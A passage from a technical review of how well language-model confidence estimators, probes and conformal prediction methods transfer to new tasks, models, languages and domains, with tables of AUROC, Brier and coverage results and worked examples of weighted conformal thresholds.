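| Gemma endorses its answer | 0.986 | 0.868 | 0.934 | 0.587 |
| The same, wrong answers only | 0.958 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.573 |
| A changed answer is now right | 0.621 | 0.862 | 0.477 | 0.547 |

The last row covers wrong answers that Gemma changed when it got a second attempt. In the first row, the two probes had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, but the MNLI probe worked very well on TriviaQA. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why transfer succeeded in one direction and nearly failed in the other. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the MNLI probe learned a general signal of error that is present in TriviaQA, while the TriviaQA probe relied on features specific to trivia. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

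The 0.934 AUROC measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict on its own answer, not how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, Gemma endorsed 68% of its wrong answers. Neither probe transferred for predicting whether a revised answer is right, the prediction that would matter most for fixing errors.

Xiao and colleagues got much better results with a correctness model, this time for actual correctness. After training on MMLU, it had an AUROC of 0.896 on TriviaQA, against 0.895 for a correctness model trained on TriviaQA itself. P(True) reached 0.839 with no training, so the language model had most of the ranking ability before fine-tuning, probably because it can often recognise a wrong answer from its own knowledge. A linear probe has to learn its direction entirely from the training task. MMLU and TriviaQA also depend heavily on factual knowledge, and Azizian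 and colleagues' probes transferred best between tasks of that kind, so the result doesn't show that a correctness model trained on trivia could judge mathematical proofs.

### Does the probability level transfer?

The correctness model trained on MMLU lost its calibration on TriviaQA, where its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the model trained on TriviaQA. This matches task A in the example. Xiao and colleagues then fitted a spline calibrator on 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 graded answers, which reduced ECE to 0.031 without changing AUROC.

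Yang and colleagues measured only the level, but did so for every pair of seven datasets. Their probes use the hidden states at the last token of the question, averaged over all layers. The table gives some of their results for the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, as Brier scores against the expected accuracy on each question. MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Trained on | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
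|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.138 | 0.155 | 0.121 |
| SimpleQA | 0.334 | 0.013 | 0.534 | 0.451 | 0.319 |
| GSM8K | 0.292 | 0.604 | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.114 |
| MATH | 0.263 | 0.481 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.127 |
| MMLU | 0.206 | 0.235 | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| *Olmo's accuracy* | *49%* | *2%* | *93%* | *90%* | *70%* |

They conclude that probes transfer reasonably well within a domain, especially mathematics, but not consistently between domains. The accuracies in the last row suggest a simpler pattern, that probes transfer worst between datasets with very different accuracies. The largest errors occur between SimpleQA, where Olmo is almost always wrong, and the two mathematics sets, where it is almost always right. Transfer from SimpleQA to TriviaQA also failed, although both contain factual questions. Its Brier score of 0.334 is worse than the 0.275 from random numbers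 between 0 and 1, and this transfer was also worse than random for the other two models they tested, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b.

In the worst cases, the probe did little more than predict the model's accuracy on its training task. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe trained on GSM8K had a Brier score of 0.86 on SimpleQA. Always predicting 0.96, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, would have scored between 0.84 and 0.88.

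Similar accuracy on two tasks can also make transfer between them look better than it is. Olmo's GSM8K probe had a Brier score of 0.050 on MATH. The model's stated confidence had the same score after isotonic regression on MATH labels, although that confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with expected accuracy. A good Brier score on MATH therefore requires very little information about which problems are hard for Olmo, as long as the average confidence is about 90%.

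The TriviaQA probe for gpt-oss-20b is an exception that accuracy can't explain. It scored 0.027 on GSM8K, slightly better than the 0.029 of the probe trained on GSM8K. The model's accuracy is 65% on TriviaQA and 96% on GSM8K, so a probe that only carried over the TriviaQA average would have scored at least 0.094. This probe correctly gave the mathematics questions higher confidence, though the corresponding probe for Olmo did so only partly.

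Kumaran and colleagues' MNLI probe ranks answers very well, but it may also have a calibration problem. Their figures imply that Gemma endorsed about 91% of its answers on TriviaQA but only 46% on the MNLI items, so a probe fitted to MNLI could easily give probabilities that are too low on TriviaQA. They report only AUROC for the transfer, which does not measure calibration.

When confidence scores are too high or too low overall, a fixed acceptance threshold also becomes unreliable. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and tried to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on the seventh. With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34% on average, but in a fifth of the tests they accepted 69% or more. A threshold from split conformal prediction reduced the average to 25%, but the probes still accepted 47% or more in the worst fifth. A more cautious conformal method for multiple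 tasks accepted only 9% of wrong answers on average, but it also accepted only 24% of right answers, compared with 56% for the split conformal threshold. A stricter threshold can therefore limit how many wrong answers are accepted, but when the probe ranks answers poorly, it also rejects most of the right ones.

### Transfer between models and languages

Transfer to a new language model seems easier than transfer to a new task. Xiao and colleagues tested their correctness model on MMLU answers from two models that had contributed no training data. They compared it with each model's P(True) and with a correctness model trained specifically on that model's answers.

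| Model that answers | Estimator | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Its own P(True) | 0.643 | 0.042 |
| Phi-3-mini | Trained on its answers | 0.853 | 0.026 |
| Phi-3-mini | Trained on eight other models | 0.876 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | Its own P(True) | 0.861 | 0.074 |
| Qwen3-32B | Trained on its answers | 0.876 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3-32B | Trained on eight other models | 0.877 | 0.029 |

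Both the ranking and the level of confidence transferred. The general model was trained on about eight times as many graded answers as each specific model, which may explain part of its advantage. Even if it only matched the specific models, it would be useful, because nobody would have to grade a new model's answers before estimating its confidence.

One reason for this success is that a model has little advantage in predicting its own correctness. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama3-70B would answer correctly, they reached accuracies of 77.6% and 78.2%, respectively. The same questions also tend to be hard for different models. When the training prompts contained only the question, the chosen option and the answering model's name, removing the name reduced AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. The correctness model therefore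 seems to rely mainly on the question and answer, which come from the same dataset whichever model is answering.

For transfer between languages, the main evidence comes from *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, whose estimator learns from agreement between answers instead of correctness. Its training works as follows:

1. Sample two answers to each unlabelled question and record B = 1 if they match and B = 0 if they don't.
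2. Train a logistic regression to predict B from the hidden state at the end of the first answer.
3. Correct the output with isotonic regression on pairs of answers from other questions.

Let S be an answer's self-consistency, the probability that another sampled answer would match it. Let B be the result of a single such comparison, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. B is a very noisy estimate of S for one question, but among answers with the same score U, the average of B equals the average of S, or E[B | U] = E[S | U]. Pooling single comparisons across many questions can therefore replace sampling each question many times, and the finished estimator needs only one answer per question.

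Self-consistency is only a substitute for correctness. If C is the final confidence and Z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, then

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|

The paper proves that the average of the first term on the right shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/6), apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of questions. Halving the bound therefore takes about 64 times as many questions. More data does not shrink the second term. For example, if a model repeats an answer 90% of the time but such answers are right only 60% of the time, a perfect estimate of self-consistency is 30 points too high as a confidence score.

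The proof also requires questions from the target distribution. In practice, the learned estimator still had a lower ECE than raw token probabilities when transferred between groups of languages. The experiments covered nine reasoning models with at most 14 billion parameters. People who can collect questions in a new domain but cannot grade answers could also rerun the whole procedure, which requires sampling two answers per question.

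### Why estimators fail on new tasks

The simplicity of linear probes is probably not the main reason they transfer poorly. Azizian and colleagues replaced the linear probe with 16 small neural networks and a learned rule for choosing between them. When trained on six tasks, this model did no better on the seventh than a linear probe trained on the same data, even when they used the seventh task to choose the training settings.

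Narrow training data is a better explanation, but adding tasks helps only if the right ones are included. Linear probes trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on that task. But a single linear probe trained on all seven did almost as well as seven separate probes. So one direction can work reasonably well for all these tasks, but labels from six of them aren't enough to find it.

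Another experiment supports the idea that tasks depend on different features. It restricted the probe for the seventh task to a weighted sum of the other six probes, with weights chosen using labels from the seventh task. This probe still performed worse than an unrestricted one, so the other six lacked something useful for the seventh task. This is stronger evidence than the cosine similarities because it compares predictions rather than coefficients.

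Mixing training datasets had inconsistent effects on the level of confidence in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Adding GSM8K to TriviaQA as training data improved gpt-oss-20b's Brier score on MMLU from 0.107 to 0.082, better than the 0.088 from training on MMLU itself. For Qwen3-8B, the same addition worsened the score from 0.126 to 0.142.

Changes in wording and answer format can also affect transfer. The clearest example in the review by Azizian and colleagues is a 2024 experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, in which probes trained on true and false statements lost roughly 20% of their accuracy when the statements contained negations. But the correctness model ranked answers equally well on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, which is not, so a change of format doesn't always make the ranking worse. None of these transfer experiments asked the same questions in both formats,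 which would be necessary to isolate the effect of format.

Difficulty cues are the best explanation for the large level errors. Yang and colleagues' probes take only the question as input, and SimpleQA and TriviaQA both contain short factual questions. Olmo gets almost all SimpleQA questions wrong but half of TriviaQA questions right, so a probe trained on SimpleQA can wrongly learn that short factual questions almost always get a wrong answer. An estimator that also has the answer can check it. Adding the chosen option to the question raised the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' general correctness model by about 7 percentage points.

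Kumaran and colleagues ruled out difficulty as a full explanation for their probe's success within TriviaQA. Words and text lengths alone predicted Gemma's verdict with an AUROC of only 0.564. After they accounted for Gemma's stated confidence, its verdict and how often it answered the question correctly in 20 attempts, the probe still improved predictions of whether Gemma would change its answer, from 0.919 to 0.958. But they ran these controls within one task, so the TriviaQA probe's failure on MNLI could still come from cues that only work for trivia. Running the same controls on the transferred probes would help settle this.

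## Weighted conformal prediction when exchangeability fails

Azizian and colleagues found with their probes that a conformal threshold fitted on some tasks can fail badly on another. Weighted conformal prediction restores the coverage guarantee under covariate shift by giving more weight to calibration examples that are more typical of the target domain.

### Where the proof uses exchangeability

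*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) rewrites the standard coverage proof so that it uses exchangeability in only one step. The earlier example had nine calibration scores and a target coverage of 80%. If we see those nine scores and the score of the new question's correct answer, but don't know which is the new one, exchangeability implies that each of the ten has probability 1/10 of being the new one.

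The proof uses exchangeability only to give each score a probability of 1/10. If the probabilities differed but were known, we could add them up, starting from the lowest score, until they reached 80%, and the rest of the proof would still work.

Under covariate shift, these probabilities are easy to derive. The calibration examples have density p_s(x) · P(y | x), and the new one has density p_t(x) · P(y | x), which equals w(x) · p_s(x) · P(y | x), where w is the density ratio. If example i is the new one, the joint density of all n + 1 examples is

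w(xᵢ) · Πⱼ p_s(xⱼ) · P(yⱼ | xⱼ)

The product is the same whichever example is new, so it cancels, and the probability that example i is the new one is w(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all n + 1 weights. Tibshirani and colleagues call data "weighted exchangeable" if its joint density splits in this way, into one factor per example and a function that does not depend on the order of the examples.

Jonkers and Ziegel (2026) explain in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* that such probabilities exist for any kind of shift. However, they are often hard to calculate. The simple formula requires a target that doesn't depend on the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses cases where the target does depend on that data because someone looks at the calibration results before choosing what to test next.

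### The weighted threshold

The weighted version of split conformal prediction works as follows:

1. Compute the nonconformity scores of the correct answers in the calibration set, as before.
2. Give each calibration example the weight w(xᵢ) and the new question the weight w(x), and divide all the weights by their sum.
3. Find the lowest score at which the calibration examples at or below it have a total share of at least 1 − α. This is the threshold.
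4. If even the highest score doesn't reach that share, set the threshold to infinity.

The method treats the new question's unknown score as infinite, so the question's weight counts in the sum but never towards the share. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change the result, so a domain classifier's odds can be used directly as weights. The guarantee assumes covariate shift, overlap and exact density ratios.

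In the nine-score example, suppose the six lowest scores have a weight of 1 and the three highest have a weight of 3, so questions that are hard for the model are more common in the target. The calibration weights sum to 15. The table shows how the threshold depends on the new question's weight.

| Weights | Total | Share at or below 0.8 | Share at or below 0.9 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
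| All equal to 1 | 10 | 80% | 90% | 0.8 |
| Weighted, new question 3 | 18 | 67% | 83% | 0.9 |
| Weighted, new question 5 | 20 | 60% | 75% | Infinite |

With a threshold of 0.9, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.1. For the earlier question with probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the set grows from {A, B} to {A, B, C}.

With an infinite threshold, the set contains every option. This is valid because a set of all the options always contains the correct one, but it tells the user nothing. The calibration data simply has too few examples of this kind of question. In general, the threshold is infinite when

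w(x) > α / (1 − α) · Σᵢ w(xᵢ)

The limit is a quarter of the total calibration weight for 80% coverage (3.75 in the example) and a ninth for 90% coverage (about 1.7). At 90% coverage, a new question with a weight of 3 would therefore also get the full set.

These full sets count towards the guarantee, which is an average over test questions. If a fifth of the target questions get every option, coverage on the rest needs to be only 75% for the average to reach 80%. A weighted method's coverage figure therefore means little without the share of full sets.

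Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. They fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data and used another quarter for calibration. To simulate covariate shift, they sampled the test data with probabilities that depended on two of the inputs. The target coverage was 90%, and these are averages over 5,000 random splits:

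| Test data and method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, unweighted | 90.2% |
| Shift, unweighted | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, weights from logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shift, weights from random forests | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more across splits with weighting than without it. Unweighted conformal prediction showed almost the same variation when its calibration set was reduced to the effective sample size, so the smaller effective sample explains the increase. The test conditions were also favourable for estimating weights, because there were only five inputs and the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Weights estimated with random forests sometimes gave much longer intervals.

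### How errors in the weights reduce coverage

In practice, the weights are estimates, and the guarantee weakens accordingly. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ · E_source|ŵ(X) − w(X)|

where ŵ is the estimated weight. In the two-topic example, the overconfident domain classifier gave weights of 1/9 and 9 instead of 1/3 and 3. After rescaling these weights to average 1, the penalty is 21 points, so a 90% target guarantees only 69%. Using no weights at all has a penalty of 50 points.

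This is a worst case that ignores the direction of the error. If topic B has the higher nonconformity scores, overweighting it makes the sets too large and raises coverage above 90%.

*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that errors in the estimated weights affect coverage only if they are related to the nonconformity score. If a classifier gives long questions too much weight, but long and short questions have the same distribution of scores, coverage stays the same. In simulations, the error that affected coverage could be a tenth of the total error or less. However, nobody can measure this part of the error from the calibration data and the estimated weights alone, because the same data would arise if the estimated weights were correct.

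Lei and Candès also show that the guarantee holds without overlap if the weights are correct. A question of a kind absent from the source has infinite weight, so it gets the full set of possible answers. Estimated weights often don't provide this protection. In the wing-section test, random forests sometimes gave a probability of 1 that an input came from the target, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid infinite weights. Such limits prevent numerical problems, but they can also replace an infinite threshold with a finite one that the data don't support.

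One remedy, from Jonkers and Ziegel, is to put a lower and an upper limit on each weight and use the least favourable combination. For the nine scores with a new-question weight of 3, this means giving the scores at or below a candidate threshold their lowest weights and everything else its highest. If every weight could be off by up to 10%, the share of the weight at or below 0.9 is at least 13.5 / (13.5 + 3.3) ≈ 80.4%, so the threshold stays at 0.9. With errors of up to 20%, the share could be as low as 12 / (12 + 3.6) ≈ 77%, and the threshold becomes infinite.

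### Doubly robust intervals

Lei and Candès developed their method for medical questions such as how an untreated patient would have fared with treatment. The treated patients are the source, the whole population is the target, and each patient's weight is 1 divided by their probability of treatment. Researchers know this probability in a randomised trial but have to estimate it in other studies.

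Their intervals are doubly robust, so coverage is approximately right in large samples if either the weights or the model's predicted quantiles are accurate. Suppose a model predicts an interval for each patient that contains 90% of the outcomes for patients with the same characteristics. Let the nonconformity score be the distance from the outcome to the nearest endpoint of the interval, with a negative sign if the outcome falls inside. The score is then zero or less for 90% of the outcomes at every input, and therefore for 90% of the outcomes in any weighted mixture of inputs. The threshold is therefore near zero whatever the weights are.

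In simulations with 1,000 patients and 10 or 100 input variables, the intervals' coverage was almost exactly the 95% target in all eight settings. Overlap was good, since the probability of treatment was always between 25% and 50% and the true weights differed by at most a factor of two.

Double robustness helps less for a language model in a new domain, because accurate quantiles at every target input mean that the model's uncertainty is already accurate at those inputs and needs little correction. When the model's uncertainty is wrong, coverage again depends on the weights. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) instead corrects the estimated miss rate at each candidate threshold for errors in the weights, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

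### Kernel mean matching and regions of overlap

Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, avoid domain classifiers and choose the weights directly. Kernel mean matching turns each input into a list of features φ(x), determined by a kernel (a measure of similarity between inputs), and finds weights that make the average features of the source and target agree:

minimise ‖(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ φ(zⱼ)‖²

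Here x₁ to xₙ are the calibration inputs and z₁ to zₘ are unlabelled target inputs. Each weight must lie between 0 and a ceiling, and the weights must average about 1. If topic were the only feature, the method would recover the weights 1/3 and 3 from the two-topic example.

Their bound on the coverage error has a term for the remaining mismatch in features, a term for how well the features describe the scores, and a term for noise:

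(5 + √(½ ln(1/δ))) / √ESS

The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and ESS is the effective sample size. For δ = 0.05 and an ESS of 100, the noise term alone is 0.62, and reducing it to 0.05 would require an ESS of about 15,500. The bound therefore helps explain the trade-off between matching the target and keeping the weights even, but it is not useful as a practical guarantee.

A selective version of kernel mean matching, SKMM, drops target inputs that have too little support in the source. It gives each target input a weight between 0 and 1, fits these weights jointly with the source weights, and keeps the half of the target inputs with the largest weights. It then reruns ordinary kernel mean matching on that half.

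Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested both versions on five molecular property prediction tasks. The target domain was the 15% of molecules least like the average, and the weights used 64 features from the prediction model. The table gives the average absolute difference between actual and target coverage for target levels from 50% to 90%.

| Dataset | Unweighted | Logistic classifier | Kernel matching | Selective version |
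|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| Tox21 | 0.409 | 0.073 | 0.053 | 0.015 |
| BBB-Martins | 0.424 | 0.396 | 0.319 | 0.213 |
| hERG | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| HIV | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.087 | 0.013 |

Weights from a logistic classifier made coverage on the HIV dataset worse than using no weights. Kernel matching improved coverage on all five datasets, but coverage on BBB-Martins was still off by 32 points.

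The results for the selective version apply only to the molecules it kept, while the other methods had to handle all of them. Its average error was 55% lower than that of the best earlier method in the comparison. Kernel matching without selection lowered the error by only about 19% relative to the same method, so most of the gain came from leaving out half of the targets. Selection doesn't solve the problem for the omitted targets, but it can be sensible if someone else can deal with them.

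### Label shift

Under label shift, the weight depends on the correct label, which is unknown for the new question. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test each candidate label using the weight that would apply if that label were correct. They estimate the class ratios from unlabelled target data.

In the nine-score example, suppose the six lowest scores belong to a class with weight 1 and the three highest to a class with weight 3. With a 75% coverage target, the threshold for a candidate from the class with weight 1 is 0.8, because 12/16 of the weight lies at or below that score. For a candidate from the other class, only 12/18 of the weight lies at or below 0.8, so the threshold rises to 0.9.

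An alternative that needs no target data is to set a separate threshold for each class. If each class has 90% coverage, so does any mixture of the classes. This requires at least nine labelled examples of every class for a finite threshold at 90%, and the prediction sets can be large if some classes are hard to recognise.

Both methods suit tasks with meaningful categories, such as sorting customer messages by type. For exam questions, the labels are the letters A to D, and the difference between a new subject and the old one rarely comes from how often each letter is correct.

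### Fixed weights and a penalty for any shift

The methods above assume a particular kind of shift. In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), Barber and colleagues drop this assumption and accept a loss of coverage instead. The user chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration example before seeing the data, and gives the new question a weight of 1. In the notation of *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), the guarantee is

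coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(Z, Zⁱ), with w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + Σⱼ wⱼ)

where Z is the sequence of calibration examples followed by the test example, and Zⁱ is the same sequence after swapping example i with the test example. The total-variation distance d_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the data is exchangeable, swapping changes nothing and the penalty is zero.

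Suppose 900 old calibration examples have a distance of 0.2 and 100 recent ones have a distance of 0.02. The table shows the effect of reducing the weight of the old examples while the recent ones keep a weight of 1.

| Weight of old examples | Largest possible loss of coverage | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2 points | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 10.5 points | 331 |
| 0 | 2.0 points | 100 |

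The bound holds under conditional shift (for example, a new grading rule), which density ratios can't correct. But the distances in the bound depend on the correct answers in the target domain, so unlabelled data isn't enough to calculate the penalty.

Fixed weights also do little when all the calibration data comes from one source domain. If every example has the same distance d from the target, the penalty is close to d for any weights with a large sum. Tiny weights would reduce the penalty, but they would leave most of the total weight on the new question and make the threshold infinite. The method is more useful when some calibration data is known to be closer to the target, such as recent examples in a time series.

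### Coverage for the calibration set in hand

The guarantees of Tibshirani, Barber and their colleagues, like the ordinary conformal guarantee, hold on average over calibration sets, so a user's particular set can give too little coverage. Pournaderi notes that even without a shift, large calibration sets give less than the target coverage about half the time. In simulations with 2,000 calibration examples and a 95% target, coverage fell below the target for 53% of calibration sets with the ordinary threshold and no shift, and for 50% with the weighted threshold and a mild shift.

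A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee means that coverage is at least 1 − α for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. Without a shift, raising the coverage level by √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) is enough to achieve this. With n = 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.05, the increase is 3.9 percentage points, so someone who needs 90% coverage would set the threshold for 93.9%.

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) extends the guarantee to weighted data through rejection sampling. If B is the largest possible weight, the method keeps each calibration example with probability w(xᵢ)/B. The examples it keeps follow the target distribution, so an exact binomial bound on the miss rate applies.

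In the two-topic example, B is 3. The method keeps all 25 answers on topic B and about one in nine of the 75 answers on topic A, leaving about 33, three quarters of them on topic B. When the weights are uncertain, it uses an interval for each weight and picks the most cautious threshold the intervals allow. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) adapts this to label shift, which is simpler because it needs only one weight per class.

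Rejection sampling is random, so two people with the same calibration data can get different prediction sets. It also discards a lot of data when a few weights are large. Pournaderi gives an example in which a small group makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target. The largest weight is 21, so rejection sampling keeps only about 5% of the calibration data, even though the shift doesn't affect 99% of the target.

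Pournaderi's alternative keeps all the data and raises the coverage level of the weighted threshold. Apart from smaller terms, the necessary increase is √(2σ² ln(1/δ) / n), with

σ² = α²K² + (1 − 2α)Λ

K² is the average squared weight over the source. Λ is α times the average weight over the fraction α of the target where the weights are largest. In the example with α = 0.05, σ² is 0.24, compared with 1.0 for a bound that uses only the largest weight. The method therefore needs roughly a quarter as much data as that bound implies.

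With 2,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.05, the full formula raises the level from 95% to about 97.8%. With 500 examples, it would raise the level by 5.9 points, past 100%, so the certified set contains every answer.

Pournaderi proves that, for some distributions of scores, coverage under any threshold rule must vary between calibration sets by an amount proportional to √(K²α(1 − α) / n). Because n/K² is roughly the effective sample size, this is the same effect as in the wing-section test.

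Rejection sampling tends to give smaller sets when large weights are common in the target, and the weighted threshold tends to do so when they are rare and the calibration set is large. If the shift is small, an unweighted threshold can be better than both. In Pournaderi's example, the total-variation distance between source and target is only 0.01, so an unweighted PAC threshold for 96% coverage on the source guarantees 95% on the target. This approach no longer works once the distance reaches α.

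These PAC guarantees also depend on the weights. If each weight is a single estimate, they hold for the distribution that the estimates describe, and coverage on the real target can be lower by an unknown amount. In Pournaderi's simulations with five input variables, logistic regression was accurate enough for a useful guarantee when its assumptions matched the shift, but a kernel estimate wasn't, mainly because it produced some very large weights. Estimating weights is likely to be much harder for a language model's hidden states, which have thousands of dimensions.

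## Coverage of language model outputs on new domains

Multiple-choice exams are the simplest test of conformal prediction for language models, because each question has a short, fixed list of answers. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested the open model LLaMA-13B on 16 MMLU subjects. The nonconformity score was 1 minus the probability of the correct option, averaged over ten prompts. They set a 90% coverage target, calibrated on one subject, and measured coverage on that subject or another.

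When the threshold was fitted and tested on the same subject, coverage stayed close to 90%. But a threshold fitted on high-school computer science gave only about 83% coverage on business ethics. Coverage stayed closer to 90% when the two subjects had similar content and accuracy, such as clinical knowledge, anatomy and high-school biology.

A single figure like 83% is imprecise. The smallest subjects have about 100 questions, so its standard error can be almost 4 points, and the threshold can depend on as few as 50 calibration questions.

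If the threshold from subject A covers less than 90% of the answers in subject B, it must be lower than B's own threshold, so B's threshold covers more than 90% of the answers in A, apart from sampling error. About half of all ordered pairs of subjects will therefore fall below the 90% target with almost any model, so the size of the shortfall is more informative than how often it occurs.

### Weighting exam questions by their meaning

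Lin and colleagues try to correct the shortfall with domain-shift-aware conformal prediction (DS-CP), which adapts weighted conformal prediction to text. It needs labelled source questions and a batch of unlabelled target questions:

1. Convert every question into a vector with a sentence-embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors.
2. Train a domain classifier on the vectors and turn its outputs into a weight ŵᵢ for each source question.
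3. Set λ to the largest of these weights.
4. Compute the weighted threshold as usual, but with λ in place of the new question's own weight.

The last step prevents infinite thresholds. The vectors have 384 dimensions, and under a large shift a target question can get a far larger weight than any source question. In the nine-score example, with six weights of 1 and three of 3, λ is 3, so the threshold for 80% coverage is 0.9. If a new question has a weight of 5, ordinary weighted conformal prediction includes every possible answer in its set, but DS-CP uses the same 0.9 threshold as for all other target questions. This makes the sets more useful but loses the exact guarantee, which relied on including every answer for unfamiliar questions.

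DS-CP can still produce an infinite threshold, in which case the prediction set for every target-domain question includes every answer option. At 90% coverage, this happens when λ is more than a ninth of the sum of the source weights. Lin and colleagues prove that λ's share of the total weight lies between 1/(ESS + 1) and 1/(√ESS + 1), where ESS is the effective sample size. The threshold is therefore always finite when ESS is at least 81 and always infinite when ESS is below 9.

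With the λ that Lin and colleagues recommend, the method becomes more cautious only when the source weights are unequal. They also expect it to become more cautious when the source has so little in common with the target that all the weights are low. But if every source weight is 0.05, λ is also 0.05, the common factor cancels, and the result is the ordinary unweighted threshold. Afrin and Shihab got nearly equal weights from a classifier that separated their tasks perfectly, and those weights would have left the threshold almost unchanged.

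### What the DS-CP theorem guarantees

The main theorem extends the total-variation bound of Barber and colleagues to weights that depend on the data. If λ is at least as large as every source weight, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ E[πᵢ · d_TV(S, Sⁱ)], with πᵢ = ŵᵢ / (Σⱼ ŵⱼ + λ)

Here S is the list of scores, Sⁱ is the same list with score i and the new question's score swapped, and the weights stay fixed. As with the earlier bound, nobody can calculate these distances without target labels, so the theorem guarantees coverage of 90% minus an unknown amount.

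That amount can be large even under covariate shift with perfect weights. Suppose every question in the two-topic example has two options, and the model's confidence is always 0.8. The nonconformity score is then 0.2 when the model is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. The distance is 0.3 for source questions on topic A and 0.1 for source questions on topic B. With correct weights, topic A has about a quarter of the total weight, so the bound allows a coverage loss of about 15 percentage points. Ordinary weighted conformal prediction guarantees no coverage loss in this case.

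Two further theorems replace these distances with simpler quantities. If the distribution of scores changes smoothly with the question's vector, the loss is small when the heavily weighted source questions lie close to the new one. The result then depends on whether questions with similar vectors are about equally hard for the model, even if they come from different subjects. This could easily fail, since changing one number in an arithmetic problem can make it much harder while barely changing its vector.

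### Results on 272 pairs of subjects

Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP on a version of MMLU with 10,000 questions, 17 subjects and six options per question. They calibrated on each subject and tested on every other one, for 272 ordered pairs, with a coverage target of 90%. They used 16 open models from nine families, including Llama 2, Mistral, Falcon and Qwen, all of which are now old.

With unweighted conformal prediction, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and several models also had a median below 90%. DS-CP raised the median for all 16 models and left fewer pairs far below the target. Given the design, we would expect a median near 90%, with about half of the ordered pairs falling short, so the smaller number of severe failures is the more important result. The prediction sets also grew, by an amount that Lin and colleagues call "modest" but show only in plots.

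In a pair-by-pair comparison of the two methods, meant to check that DS-CP doesn't simply enlarge all the sets, coverage rose most where unweighted coverage had been lowest and changed little where it had already reached 90%. This is encouraging, but raising every threshold by the same amount would produce some of the same pattern, because a pair with 97% coverage can gain at most 3 points. DS-CP also has a general safety margin. If λ is 5% of the total weight, the threshold has to cover 94.7% of the source weight to reach 90% of the total. A fairer test would compare DS-CP with an unweighted threshold that gives sets of the same average size.

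The results were similar with three embedding models, three types of domain classifier and a second nonconformity score. Setting λ below the largest weight caused coverage to fall short of the target for some pairs. Doubling λ or multiplying it by five mostly made the sets larger.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on good embeddings and weights and needs a batch of target questions, which may not be available when an application receives questions one at a time. They also warn that a large prediction set under severe shift doesn't make the model reliable. They tested only multiple-choice questions and mainly compared the method with unweighted conformal prediction. The method adds little computation, and they ran the experiments on a laptop using published model outputs.

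### Removing doubtful claims from free text

Free-text answers don't come from a short list, so a prediction set would be too large to write down. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) instead make the answer less specific until it is probably correct. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" claims less than "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky", so it is less likely to be wrong. Formally, each answer represents the set of all statements that imply it, and the answer is correct if this set contains the truth.

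Their method, conformal factuality, works as follows:

1. Use a language model to split each answer into separate claims.
2. Give each claim a score, for instance the number of times it appears in five newly sampled answers.
3. Label the claims in n calibration answers as true or false, and find for each answer the lowest threshold that removes all its false claims.
4. Sort these n thresholds and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
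5. Remove all claims below that threshold from new answers and merge the rest into a text.

Suppose an answer has four claims with scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, and only the one with a score of 2 is false. The threshold for this answer must be just above 2, which also removes the true claim with a score of 1. If calibration and test questions are exchangeable, then with probability at least 1 − α, a new answer has no false claims after filtering. An empty answer counts as correct, so the guarantee holds even if the scores are useless.

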